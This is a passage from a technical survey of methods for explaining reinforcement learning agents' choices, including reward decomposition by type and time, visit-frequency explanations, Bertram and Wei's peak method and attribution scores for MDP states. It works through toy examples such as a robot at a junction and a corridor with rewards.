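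Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty if the preferred action has no disadvantages. But their formula puts the largest advantage in MSX⁺, because the total has to be more than 0 and an empty set adds up to 0. Khan and colleagues earlier used a similar idea to explain MDP advice, but their explanations are longer because they assume the worst possible value for every reason they leave out.

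### Learning the parts

An agent that learns from experience needs a separate table of Q-values for each type. Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend a rule called decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), which they adapted from work on teams of agents. After a step from s to s′, the program adds up the tables and finds the action a⁺ with the largest total in s′. It then moves each Q_c(s, a) some way towards

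r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c on that step. Every table uses the same next action, so all the parts describe the same future.

An older rule comes from van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HRA, moves each Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ max over a′ of Q_c(s′, a′)

The maximum is now taken within a single table, so each part describes the future that would be best for that type of reward alone. At the junction, the parcel part is highest if the robot goes Right after waiting, which gives Wait 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The charger part is highest if it goes Left, which adds 4.5. The floor part is highest if it stays off the floor, which adds 0. Wait therefore totals 11.79, compared with 6.1 for Right and 5 for Left, although no robot could collect both the parcel and the charger. The robot waits, and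 because the totals are the same on the next step, it waits forever and gets a return of 0.

The table compares the parts of Wait under four learning rules, rounded to two decimal places.

| Rule | Assumption about later actions | Parcel | Wet floor | Charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | The best action overall | 7.29 | −1.80 | 0 | 5.49 |
| drSARSA | The best action overall, but a random one 10% of the time | 7.01 | −1.73 | 0.15 | 5.44 |
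| Random policy | All actions equally likely | 3.47 | −0.86 | 2.14 | 4.76 |
| HRA | The best action for each type separately | 7.29 | 0 | 4.50 | 11.79 |

The drSARSA rule evaluates the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves, so the charger gets 0.15 even though the trained robot would never go there. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried evaluating the random policy. The parts of its value add up correctly because they all refer to one policy, but the agent does not end up following that policy.

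HRA was designed to speed up learning rather than to explain actions. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tests, an agent collects fruit from ten possible locations. With one part per location, each part's value depends only on where the agent is and whether that location has fruit, so it is much easier to learn than the value of the whole board. HRA also achieved above-human scores in Ms. Pac-Man. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on HRA's totals is generally not optimal. Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already identified the underlying problem in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They found that separate Q-learning for each part leads to suboptimal behaviour overall, whereas the rule behind drSARSA does not.

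*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls states like the junction "attractors". In its simplest example, an agent can stay put or collect one of two rewards, either of which ends the episode. HRA's rule gives staying put a value of γ(r₁ + r₂), so with two equal rewards the agent never moves if γ is above 0.5. The paper reports the same problem in a maze game with fruit and ghosts. With γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but a low discount factor makes an agent ignore distant rewards. Lowering γ would not help at the junction, because HRA's robot waits whenever γ is above about 0.59 and Right is the best action only when γ is above about 0.84.

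Laroche and colleagues proposed a rule that matches drQ, and proved that its totals are optimal if every part has access to the full state. An explanation also needs each part to be correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when the Q-values are stored in tables and the conditions for ordinary Q-learning hold, each Q_c converges with probability 1 to the true value of that part under the optimal policy. The usual proof for Q-learning does not cover this, because early in training an update to one part may not bring it closer to its true value. They showed that after a finite number of updates, further updates do bring it closer.

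The theorem refers to "the" optimal policy, but when actions tie there can be several, and they may split an action's value differently. If the charger gave 6.1 instead of 5, Wait would be worth 5.49 whether the robot then went Right or Left. Its parts would be 7.29, −1.8 and 0 if the robot went Right, but 0, 0 and 5.49 if it went Left. Whether Wait was explained by the parcel or the charger would therefore depend on the tie-breaking rule.

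### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three learning rules on Cliffworld, a grid where cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure each give a separate type of reward. The grid is small enough to compute the true parts for any policy, so at each stage of training they computed them for the agent's current policy and measured how far the learned parts were from them. With drQ and drSARSA, the average error fell to nearly zero and the agent found the optimal policy. With HRA, the error stayed large and the agent did not find that policy.

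The parts also showed why HRA's agent failed. In the cell directly below the treasure, it moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Moving up would have ended the episode with the treasure. For every other action, the agent's estimates included the treasure plus some gold that it could supposedly fetch first. This is the same mistake as adding the parcel and the charger together.

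In the game Lunar Lander, the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it on a pad. The reward has separate terms for crashing, landing safely and using fuel, plus shaping rewards for staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, approaching the pad and moving slowly. Agents trained with drQ and drSARSA learned to land reliably, although they used neural networks, which the convergence theorem does not cover. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find from the explanations that shaping rewards accounted for almost every decision. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance from the pad.

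A developer would want to know this, because harmless, potential-based shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount and so cancels out of an RDX. Unless the estimates were wrong, the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander could therefore have changed which action was best.

The agent trained with HRA learned to crash, and its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The agent also had large positive estimates for some types of reward that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which could produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The error would have been hard to notice in a single Q-value, which can be positive or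 negative.

Experts made all of these discoveries while debugging their own agents. There is also some evidence from user studies. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the parts helped people identify an agent's priorities.

### Agents with a separate actor

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) extended the method to actor-critic agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. The critic has one output for each type of reward, and the actor learns from the total.

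A simple version of this performed clearly worse than the original soft actor-critic algorithm, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward type mixes the two critics and makes the total too low, so MacGlashan and colleagues took all the parts from whichever critic had the lower total. They also changed how training balances the types when improving one would harm another. With both changes, the agent did slightly better than the original on average over eight environments.

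To compare types when actions are continuous, they measure each type's influence. This is the change in the direction and strength of the push on the action when one removes that type from the total:

influence of type c = ‖∇Q − ∇(Q − Q_c)‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action. The expression simplifies to ‖∇Q_c‖, which is how steeply that part's value changes as the action changes. A type can therefore make up most of a Q-value and have almost no influence, if the agent can expect the same amount whatever it does.

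In one run, a two-legged robot crossed rough ground. At nearly every time step, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck and stood still. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found with a different algorithm.

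However, influence describes the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the parts are less closely linked to the decisions in algorithms that train the policy on the returns it actually obtains rather than on Q-values. With such an agent, the parts may be accurate predictions without having shaped the action.

### When each reward will arrive

The parts by type do not show when the rewards will come. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time, they are:

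- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes pay 4 before discounting. The drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

At the junction, the value of going Right splits by step into −2, 0 and 8.1, and the value of going Left into 5, 0 and 0. Going Right gives up 7 on the first step to gain 8.1 on the third.

Temporal reward decomposition replaces each Q-value with N + 1 numbers. The first N are the expected discounted rewards on the next N steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. To train the network on a step from s to s′, the program takes the numbers for the best action in s′, discounts them, and puts the actual reward in front. It then adds the last two numbers together to keep the list at N + 1. As expected, training only on the sum of the numbers did not work, since many different sequences have the same sum. For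 long tasks, each number can cover several steps.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing game-playing agents this way on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The new agents scored close to the originals, with no significant loss for larger values of N, and training ran about 10% slower. The explanations describe the retrained agent rather than the original, though the two had similar Q-values.

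With N = 40, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps and the Breakout agent about every fifteen, which fits how often a player can hit an alien or a brick. The Space Invaders agent expected its first two rewards at specific steps, 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. When a reward can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is also the probability of getting it, so these numbers show how sure the agent is of scoring on a given step. This doesn't hold for other rewards, because an expected reward of 5 could mean a certain 5 or an equal chance of 10 or nothing.

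The researchers also made a separate gradient-based saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the ball had the most effect on the reward expected at the next step, while the bricks mattered more for the reward expected 40 steps ahead. These maps are open to the same doubts as other saliency maps, but the difference between them is at least plausible.

In Seaquest, firing was expected to bring a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing, and after that the expected rewards were the same. It seems that if the agent did not fire now, it would do so a moment later. Comparing Q-values would show only a small preference for firing, which could equally have come from a lasting advantage.

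### Type and time together

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits an action's value by both type and time of reward. The method learns the expected reward of each type at each future step, and can do so for actions the policy would not choose. It can also learn the probability that an event, such as a collision, happens at a given step.

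They contrast this with an earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues that shows only the most likely future. If the robot again slips on the wet floor one time in ten, the most likely future still includes the full 8.1 for the parcel on the third step. The expected value, 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, accounts for the slips, but no single run returns that amount.

The method stops after a chosen number of steps, H. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part it leaves out is at most

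γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and 40 steps, this is about 0.15, which is negligible. With γ = 0.99, it is about 67 out of a largest possible value of 100, and getting it below 1 takes 459 steps. The last number in Towers and colleagues' method at least measures the value beyond the horizon, but it doesn't identify the rewards that make up that value.

### Who chooses the types

Every decomposition depends on how someone chooses the types, and van Seijen and colleagues point out that any reward function can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. At the junction, one could combine the parcel and the wet floor into a single type, "the trip to the right". The RDX against Left would then be +6.1 and −5, and the floor would no longer appear in the explanation. One could also split the parcel's reward into two equal types, perhaps one for collecting it and one for delivering it. Each would contribute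 4.05, so MSX⁺ would have to include both, making the shortest explanation longer even though the robot and its rewards are the same.

The reward types are usually the terms the designer wrote into the reward function, as in Lunar Lander. This works if the reward is a sum of meaningful terms. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, its value can't be split by type, though it could still be split by time.

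*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split the reward into types. The model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful terms, and rewrites the code to return each term separately. Another model checks the new code, and a third suggests corrections if the code fails. A simulator then runs the policy forward from the current state and records the rewards by type and time, so the agent needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on a controller that pumps water between four tanks to keep two of them at set levels. Their headline accuracy of 96.7% measures how often the system picked the right explanation tool for a user's question, not whether the types were good. Checking that the new terms add up to the original reward would not rule out a useless split.

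This approach runs a simulator, so it explains what would actually happen, assuming the simulator is accurate. It would not reveal errors in the agent's own value estimates, such as the positive values for penalties in Lunar Lander.

### Agents with several objectives

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, agents receive a separate reward for each objective by design. The user gives each objective a weight, such as 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for saving energy, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to those weights. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains which patterns of behaviour produce the trade-off, rather than splitting the value of one action.

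For each choice of weights, they record 25 episodes, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and group similar segments into clusters. They train one new policy to imitate all the segments, and others that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other, the behaviour in it presumably affects the balance between them. The table gives the returns for a simulated two-legged runner with equal weights on speed and energy saving.

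| Segments used in training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The recordings show short, slow hops in cluster 0 and long strides in clusters 1 and 2. This fits two of the results. Without the slow hops, the runner was faster and used more energy, and without the strides in cluster 2, it was slower and used less. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for cluster 0.) But removing the strides in cluster 1 also made the runner faster, which does not fit.

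The policies in the table are also imitations of the agent that Rajapakse and colleagues wanted to explain. That agent had a speed return of 1,975, about 11% more than the imitation trained on all the segments. For a simulated swimmer with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the imitation was 36% faster than the original. Some of the differences between clusters are no larger than these gaps, so they may reflect the imitation as much as the agent. The method also takes a lot of computation because each cluster requires training another policy.

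### Large parts, small differences and wrong estimates

When large parts nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can change which action appears better. The parcel's advantage of 8.1 at the junction exceeds the total disadvantages by only 1.1, so underestimating it by 14% would make Left appear better. Errors can also cancel one another. An agent that valued the parcel at 10.1 and the wet floor at −4 would have the correct Q-value for Right and would act correctly, so its behaviour would not reveal that its explanation doubled the floor's penalty.

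Large parts can also cancel within a type. If the parcel and the floor were one type, a rise in the parcel's reward could cancel out an equally large rise in the penalty, and the type's total would show neither. A finer split, or a split by time, would show both, but there would be more numbers to read and more quantities to estimate.

The parts also hold only for the current policy. Subtracting the parcel's part leaves Q-values at the junction of −2 for Right, 5 for Left and −1.8 for Wait. If the parcel had no reward, the values for Right and Left would be correct, but the value for Wait would be wrong. The robot would have no reason to fetch the parcel, so it would wait and then go Left, for a value of 4.5. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly warn that the parts can't be used to predict what an agent would do if the weights of different reward types changed and it learned a new policy.

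The parts are learned estimates, so they can also differ from the rewards the agent will actually receive. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the estimate for crashing in Lunar Lander sometimes rose above zero, although a crash can only bring a penalty. Capping the estimate at zero made it easier to interpret but did not improve the landings. They also compared each part with the rewards the agent later collected. Most matched well, but the estimate for landing stopped changing at the end of an episode while the true value kept rising. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay the same during the wait, so the estimate could not reflect how close the reward was. Adding a feature for the time since the lander stopped moving made the estimate much more accurate.

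## Tracing an action to the rewards and states ahead of it

Splitting a Q-value by type of reward does not show where the agent will collect each reward. If several rooms had parcels, the part for parcels would combine them all, so it would not show which room the robot was heading for. Reward attribution traces an action to particular future rewards or states.

### Counting visits

The system that Khan and colleagues built to advise students starts from a different way of writing a policy's value. Let λ(s) be the expected number of times the agent will visit state s, with each visit discounted by how far ahead it lies. The value of the starting state is then

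V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) R(s, π(s)), with the sum over all states s

To write a Q-value this way, one counts the visits that follow when the agent takes the action in question first. At the junction, going Right leads to the wet floor with a frequency of 1 and to the parcel with a frequency of 0.81, which are the weights of those two rewards in its Q-value. The frequencies come from one linear equation per state:

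λ(s′) = 1 (if s′ is the starting state) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

The sum for the value has one term for each state, which is far too many to list in the course-choosing problem. Khan and colleagues therefore group all the states in which a component of the reward has the same value. The rewards for choosing courses had two components with two values each, so at most four terms remained.

The system turns a term into a sentence with one of three templates. If the recommended action reaches a group of states at least twice as often as any other action, the sentence calls it the only action likely to do so. If it merely reaches them most often, the sentence gives the frequency and describes it as being as high as for any other action. Otherwise it gives only the frequency. (The first two templates also have versions for groups that the action reaches least often.)

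A true sentence of this kind can also support a bad action, which might be the likeliest to reach one good state and still be worse overall. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of terms that proves the recommended action optimal. They use the real reward for each term in the set and the lowest possible reward for each term outside it:

V_MSE = Σ λᵢ rᵢ (terms in the set) + Σ λᵢ r_min,ᵢ (terms left out)

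The set is sufficient if

V(s₀) ≥ V_MSE > Q(s₀, a) for every other action a

A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest sufficient set of terms. The program sorts the terms by how much each one raises V_MSE, then adds them in that order until the inequality is true.

At the junction, we can treat the parcel (10 or 0), the floor (−2 or 0) and the charger (5 or 0) as three components of the reward. The discounted number of steps on the way to the parcel is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the robot is off the wet floor for 1.71 of them. If the explanation includes only the parcel, we must assume a penalty of −2 on all 2.71 steps, so V_MSE is 8.1 − 5.42 = 2.68, which is less than the 5.49 for Wait. Adding the term for the 1.71 dry steps raises V_MSE to 6.1, which is more than 5.49. The explanation would therefore be that going Right leads to the parcel about 0.81 times and to a dry floor about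 1.71 times. Few people would count a dry floor as a reason for going Right, and it appears only because the method assigns the worst possible value to anything the explanation omits.

In practice the explanations were short. In the course problem, they needed one term for 134 of the 182 starting states and two for the other 48. The second problem was a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Its explanations for 382 starting states used two to six of 19 possible terms. Explanations were generally longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course problem, the second-best action's value averaged 46% of the best action's when one term was enough and 81% when two were necessary.

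One recommendation was to take CS343 and CS448, because this would lead to completing six courses by the final term about 0.86 times, as high as for any other action. That frequency is meaningful because the problem has no discounting and a student can finish only once. But the explanation doesn't show that this pair is better than the others, because the student never sees the inequality that proves it. If a student asks about a different pair, the system can fill in the same terms for that pair so the student can compare the two.

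Discounted frequencies are harder to interpret. In the handwashing problem, the explanation for doing nothing was that it leads to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to no prompt about 12.71 times. The problem lasts 100 steps, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted number of steps is about 20. A carer who read 12.71 as a count out of 100 would badly underestimate how often the system is expected to stay silent. Khan and colleagues suggest reading the discount factor as a chance that the process ends at each step, which is correct but difficult for a carer to apply.

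### Peaks in a corridor

Bertram and Wei trace actions to individual rewards without first computing the values or the policy for every state. Their method requires four things:

- Actions have certain outcomes.
- The process never ends.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are positive and depend only on the state.

Outcomes are certain in the junction example, but it doesn't meet the other requirements, so we need a different one. A robot is in a long corridor with cells numbered from 0 at the left end. It collects the reward in its cell and then has to move one cell left or right. Cell 0 has a reward of 5, cell 12 has a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. The rewards never run out.

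The method builds on a result by Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*. Once the robot reaches cell 12, the best it can do is to step out and back in again forever. It collects 10 on every second step, which is worth

10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.9⁴ × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.81) = 52.63

A reward r that the agent can return to every φ steps is worth r / (1 − γ^φ). Bertram and colleagues call this value a baseline peak because the value falls in every direction away from it. From d steps away, the reward is worth γᵈ times as much. The reward of 5 in cell 0 has a baseline peak of 26.32.

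A reward can form a peak in two other ways. If two rewards are in neighbouring cells, the agent can alternate between them, which gives a combined peak. If the agent collects a reward once on its way to somewhere better, this gives a delta peak, equal to the reward plus the value of carrying on.

Under any fixed policy, an agent in such a problem either never collects a given reward, collects it once, or keeps collecting it forever. If the agent enters the same cell twice, it takes the same action both times, and because outcomes are certain, it then repeats everything that happened between the two visits.

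### Dominance and regions

From cell 3, the reward of 10 has a value of 52.63 × 0.9⁹ = 20.39, and the reward of 5 has a value of 26.32 × 0.9³ = 19.18. Bertram and Wei say the 10 is dominant there, so the robot will go to it. From cell 2, the 5 has a value of 21.32 and the 10 has a value of 18.35, so the 5 is dominant.

Repeating the comparison for every cell divides the corridor into two regions. The robot heads for the reward of 5 from cells 0 to 2, and for the reward of 10 from cell 3 onwards. A map of these regions explains many actions at once. For example, the robot goes right from cells 3, 4 and 5 because it is heading for the 10.

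The border depends on both the rewards and the discount factor. The two rewards are equally attractive about 2.7 cells from the left end, far from the midpoint at cell 6, because the 10 is worth a longer walk. With γ = 0.95, the robot would go to the 10 from every cell, even cell 0.

### One-off rewards and their shares

If we add a reward of 3 in cell 5, the robot could collect it on every second step, which would be worth 15.79. Collecting the 3 once and continuing to the 10 is better, and makes cell 5 worth 3 + 52.63 × 0.9⁷ = 28.17.

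By Bertram and Wei's rule, the agent collects a one-off reward on the way if the value of the delta peak at the agent's present state is greater than the value of the dominant peak. From cell 3, the delta peak is worth 28.17 × 0.81 = 22.82, which is more than the dominant peak's 20.39, so the robot collects the reward of 3.

They then divide the state's value among the rewards the agent collects. Their procedure sorts the peaks by value, adds a 0 at the end, and takes the difference between each number and the next. At cell 3 the list is 22.82, 20.39 and 0. The reward of 3 contributes 2.43, or about 11% of the value, and the reward of 10 contributes 20.39, or about 89%.

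These shares are correct. The robot collects the reward of 3 after two steps, so its discounted value is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. Counting visits gives the same result, since the discounted number of visits is 0.81 for cell 5 and about 2.04 for cell 12.

### Testing the claims on the corridor

The corridor is simple enough to check these claims by solving the Bellman equation directly. The calculations below do not come from Bertram and Wei's papers. The table gives each cell's optimal value with no reward in cell 5, with a reward of 3 there, and with a reward of 5.

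| Reward in cell 5 | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.32 | 23.68 | 21.32 | 20.39 | 22.66 | 25.17 | 27.97 | 31.08 |
| 3 | 26.32 | 23.68 | 21.32 | 22.82 | 25.36 | 28.17 | 27.97 | 31.08 |
| 5 | 26.32 | 23.68 | 22.00 | 24.44 | 27.16 | 30.17 | 27.97 | 31.08 |

Bertram and Wei write that a delta peak can never be a local maximum, a state worth more than its neighbours. With a reward of 3 in cell 5, however, that cell is worth 28.17, more than cell 4 (25.36) or cell 6 (27.97). The robot collects the 3 once and moves on to a cell that is worth less. This happens whenever a one-off reward is larger than (1 − γ) times the value of the next state, which is 2.80 here.

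The mistake matters because Bertram and Wei describe the policy as climbing a hill, and they define the dominant peak as the local maximum where the climb ends. From cell 3, the values along the robot's route rise to 28.17 and then fall, so by that definition the reward of 3 would be dominant, although the robot only passes through its cell. In practice they compare the 5 with the 10, which still gives the right destination in this case.

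With a 5 in cell 5, the comparison gives the wrong destination. Bertram and Wei state that delta peaks can be ignored when looking for the dominant peak. From cell 2, repeated visits are worth 21.32 for cell 0, 19.18 for cell 5 and 18.35 for cell 12, so the comparison predicts that the robot will go left to cell 0. The robot goes right because, although the 10 is too far away to justify the trip by itself, collecting the 5 once on the way raises the total to 22.00.

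The shares are then badly wrong too. The procedure would attribute 97% of cell 2's value to the reward in cell 0, which the robot never visits, and 3% to the reward in cell 5. Along the robot's actual route, 83% of the value comes from the reward of 10 and 17% from the reward in cell 5.

The rule for one-off rewards fails in a different way when the agent has a choice of routes. Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid and a reward of 10 is in the opposite corner, six steps away. The other two corners have rewards of 2 and 1. Each lies on a shortest route to the 10, but no shortest route passes through both. From the start, the 10 alone is worth 27.97, the delta peak of the 2 is worth 29.43 and that of the 1 is worth 28.70. Both delta peaks are worth more than the dominant peak, so the rule predicts that the robot will collect both small rewards, but it collects only the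 2. The procedure would give the 2 and the 1 equal shares of about 2.5%, although the 2 contributes 5% and the 1 contributes nothing. Bertram and Wei's proof covers only the delta peak with the highest value.

The peaks still give the correct values throughout the corridor. Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Memoryless Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, calculate the value of any state from a list of peaks and follow the policy by always moving to the neighbour with the highest value. From cell 2, the robot moves right because cell 3 has a higher value (24.44) than cell 1 (23.68), and continuing this way shows where it ends up. The safe way to explain an action is therefore to follow the route and record the rewards along it. This takes longer than comparing a few peaks, but it avoids all three errors.

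### A share of the value is not a share of the reason

Even correct shares of an action's value can mislead someone who asks why the policy chose that action over another. With a reward of 3 in cell 5, going right from cell 3 is worth 22.82 and going left is worth 19.18, a difference of 3.64. Without that reward, the difference would be only 1.21. The reward therefore accounts for two thirds of the difference, although it provides only 11% of the value of going right.

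Shares of the value also leave out rewards the agent passes up. The reward of 5 in cell 0 has no share of the value at cell 3, and Bertram and Wei point out that removing a dominated peak would not change the state's value. But anyone who asks why the robot didn't go left needs to know about the 5, because it is why the lead is so small.

Khan and colleagues' method gives yet another answer, an explanation that mentions only the 10. The lowest possible reward in the corridor is 0, so this explanation has a V_MSE of 20.39. That exceeds the 19.18 for going left, so the explanation can leave out the 3. This is reasonable, since the robot would go right even if the 3 weren't there.

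Counting visits also works when outcomes are uncertain, rewards are negative or the process ends. The peak method is fast because it is more restricted. In tests on a grid of 2,500 cells, Bertram and colleagues found it much faster than value iteration when there were few rewards, and its running time did not depend on the discount factor. For the version that works from a list of peaks, running time does not depend on the number of states either.

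In *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance*, Bertram, Wei and Zambreno (2022) later extend the method to problems that end when the agent reaches a positive reward, and use it to keep simulated air taxis apart. Fast computation matters there because aircraft computers are slow and the other aircraft keep moving. Bertram et al. still treat outcomes as certain and describe the method as unsuitable for MDPs in general.

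### Scores for states on the way to a goal

Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, allow for uncertain outcomes but replace the rewards with a single target state t. They ask how important another state s is for reaching t. If the policy is fixed, the answer is

importance of s = P(the agent visits s and later reaches t) / P(the agent reaches t)

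The score of a state s is the proportion of successful runs that pass through s before reaching the target. It ranges from 0, when no successful run visits s, to 1, when every successful run does. The starting state and the target always have a score of 1. An earlier paper, *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), used nearly the same quantity to choose which of a policy's decisions to keep in a compact description of the policy.

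The score of a path is the proportion of successful runs that begin with that exact sequence of steps. If no policy is fixed, Kobialka and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest scores that each state or path could have under any policy with a chance of success.

In the main example, a customer can apply for a loan directly or ask for a consultation first. A direct application has no errors 95% of the time. The bank may still ask for a consultation, during which the customer can reapply or get angry and quit. The state in which the bank evaluates the completed application has a range of 1 to 1, because nobody gets a loan without passing through it. The state "angry" has a range of 0 to 0, and the path that begins with an error-free direct application has a range of 0.9 to 1.

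The lower end of this last range is surprising because 95% of direct applications are free of errors. A customer who never gave up would produce a score of 0.95. To lower it to 0.9, the customer would have to give up more often after an error-free application than after one with an error. The range therefore includes the effects of self-defeating policies that nobody would follow on purpose. Kobialka and colleagues also offer a version that considers only policies with the best possible chance of success, which they expect to be more useful in practice.

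The path's score applies only to customers who apply directly. It can't show whether applying directly was better than asking for a consultation first.

### What a high score means

A state can be indispensable without helping the agent. Suppose the robot at the junction again slips one time in ten, and the target is the parcel. Every successful run crosses the wet floor, so the wet floor scores 1, although it is the only place where the robot can fail. The definition divides by the probability of success, which removes the failures from the calculation. Kobialka and colleagues also define an absolute score without this division. Here the wet floor and the state just before the parcel would both score 0.9, so the absolute score would not identify the wet floor as the dangerous part either.

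Because these scores replace the rewards with a target, they describe how an agent reaches a goal that someone has already specified. The charger plays no role in them, so they cannot explain why the robot prefers the parcel to the charger.

The method works best in a grid world in the paper where an agent has to fetch a key, pass through a door in a river of lava, and reach a green square. A map of the scores marks three squares as indispensable and six lava squares as fatal. For most other squares the range is nearly useless, because one successful policy visits the square and another avoids it. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are most informative when the range is narrow.

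### Computing the ranges

For a fixed policy, the score is a ratio of two probabilities that existing software can calculate. Finding the lowest and highest scores over all policies is harder. Making the best choice in each state separately produces a policy that maximises the chance of reaching a target, but this method doesn't work for a ratio. A policy can raise a state's score by failing more often on the routes that avoid that state, which lowers the chance of success.

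Kobialka and colleagues therefore treat the task as an optimisation problem:

1. They make two copies of every state, one for runs that have already visited s and one for runs that have not. The policy can then act differently in the two cases.
2. They introduce variables for the probability of each action in each state, and for the probability of reaching the target from each state.
3. A solver finds the lowest or highest ratio that is consistent with the transition probabilities.

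The equations multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown success probabilities, which makes the problem quadratic and hard to solve. If we consider only policies with the highest probability of success, the denominator of the ratio is constant. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy then achieves each end of the range, so every action probability can be 0 or 1. This makes the problem linear with some integer variables, which is usually much faster to solve.

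They tested the method on five case studies. Two use records of loan applications, one uses records from a service that tests programming skills, and one uses Spotify listening sessions. For these four, they first used software to learn an MDP from the records. The fifth is an artificial model of vaccination during an epidemic. The table gives the average time in seconds to compute one end of a range, with a limit of an hour per problem.

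| Case study | All policies (quadratic) | Best policies (quadratic) | Best policies (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Loans, 2012 | 1,617 (66 of 258 unfinished) | 2.95 | 0.02 |
| Loans, 2017 | 23.3 (1 of 316 unfinished) | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| Epidemic, population 19 | not tried | 1,754 (38 of 78 unfinished) | 0.05 |

The Spotify models were the most difficult, because a single state could have thousands of possible next states. For these, the researchers tried only the linear version, and only to find the lower end of the range for ten states per model. Most of these problems were solved within an hour, but more ran out of time as the models grew. The linear version relies on a very large constant, which can cause rounding errors, but its results differed from those of the quadratic version by less than 0.0004 on average.

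The tests therefore support the claim that the scores are feasible to compute, but the explanations are less impressive. For the 2012 loan records, the states marked as indispensable include creating an application and accepting an offer, which any bank employee could have listed. The states marked as detrimental are more interesting, and include very long phone calls about incomplete information. But the model comes from past records, and a long call may be a sign that an application was already in trouble, so shortening the calls would not necessarily produce more loans.

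All the scores in these tests are ranges over many policies, so they describe the process rather than any one agent's reasons. Kobialka and colleagues also define the score for a fixed policy, which is closer to the question "why this action?", but none of the five case studies uses it to explain an agent's choice. The researchers plan to extend the method to agents with neural networks, which would first require a way to turn what the network has learned into a set of states.

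## Cases in which the methods give different reasons

When two methods give different reasons for the same action, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. This depends on what each explanation is supposed to describe accurately.

### A cost that does not change the action

The wet floor at the junction has a Shapley value of 0 for the robot's behaviour, and drying it would not change the action. But reward decomposition includes it as a disadvantage of 2, because it lowers the value of going Right by that amount.

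All of this is correct, because the 0 describes the choice of action and the 2 describes how good that action is. Left would become the better action only if the penalty exceeded 3.1.

The wet floor's Shapley value of 0 also depends on what else the robot might find at the junction. Suppose there is always a charger and always a parcel, but the parcel is worth either 10 or 8 and the floor is either wet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot now goes Left only when the parcel is worth 8 and the floor is wet, because Right is then worth only 4.48. When the parcel is worth 10 and the floor is wet, the Q-values and the action are the same as in the original problem, but the wet floor's Shapley value for going Right is now −0.125. It is negative because an observer who learns that the floor is wet before learning what the parcel is worth has to lower the probability of Right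 from 0.75 to 0.5.

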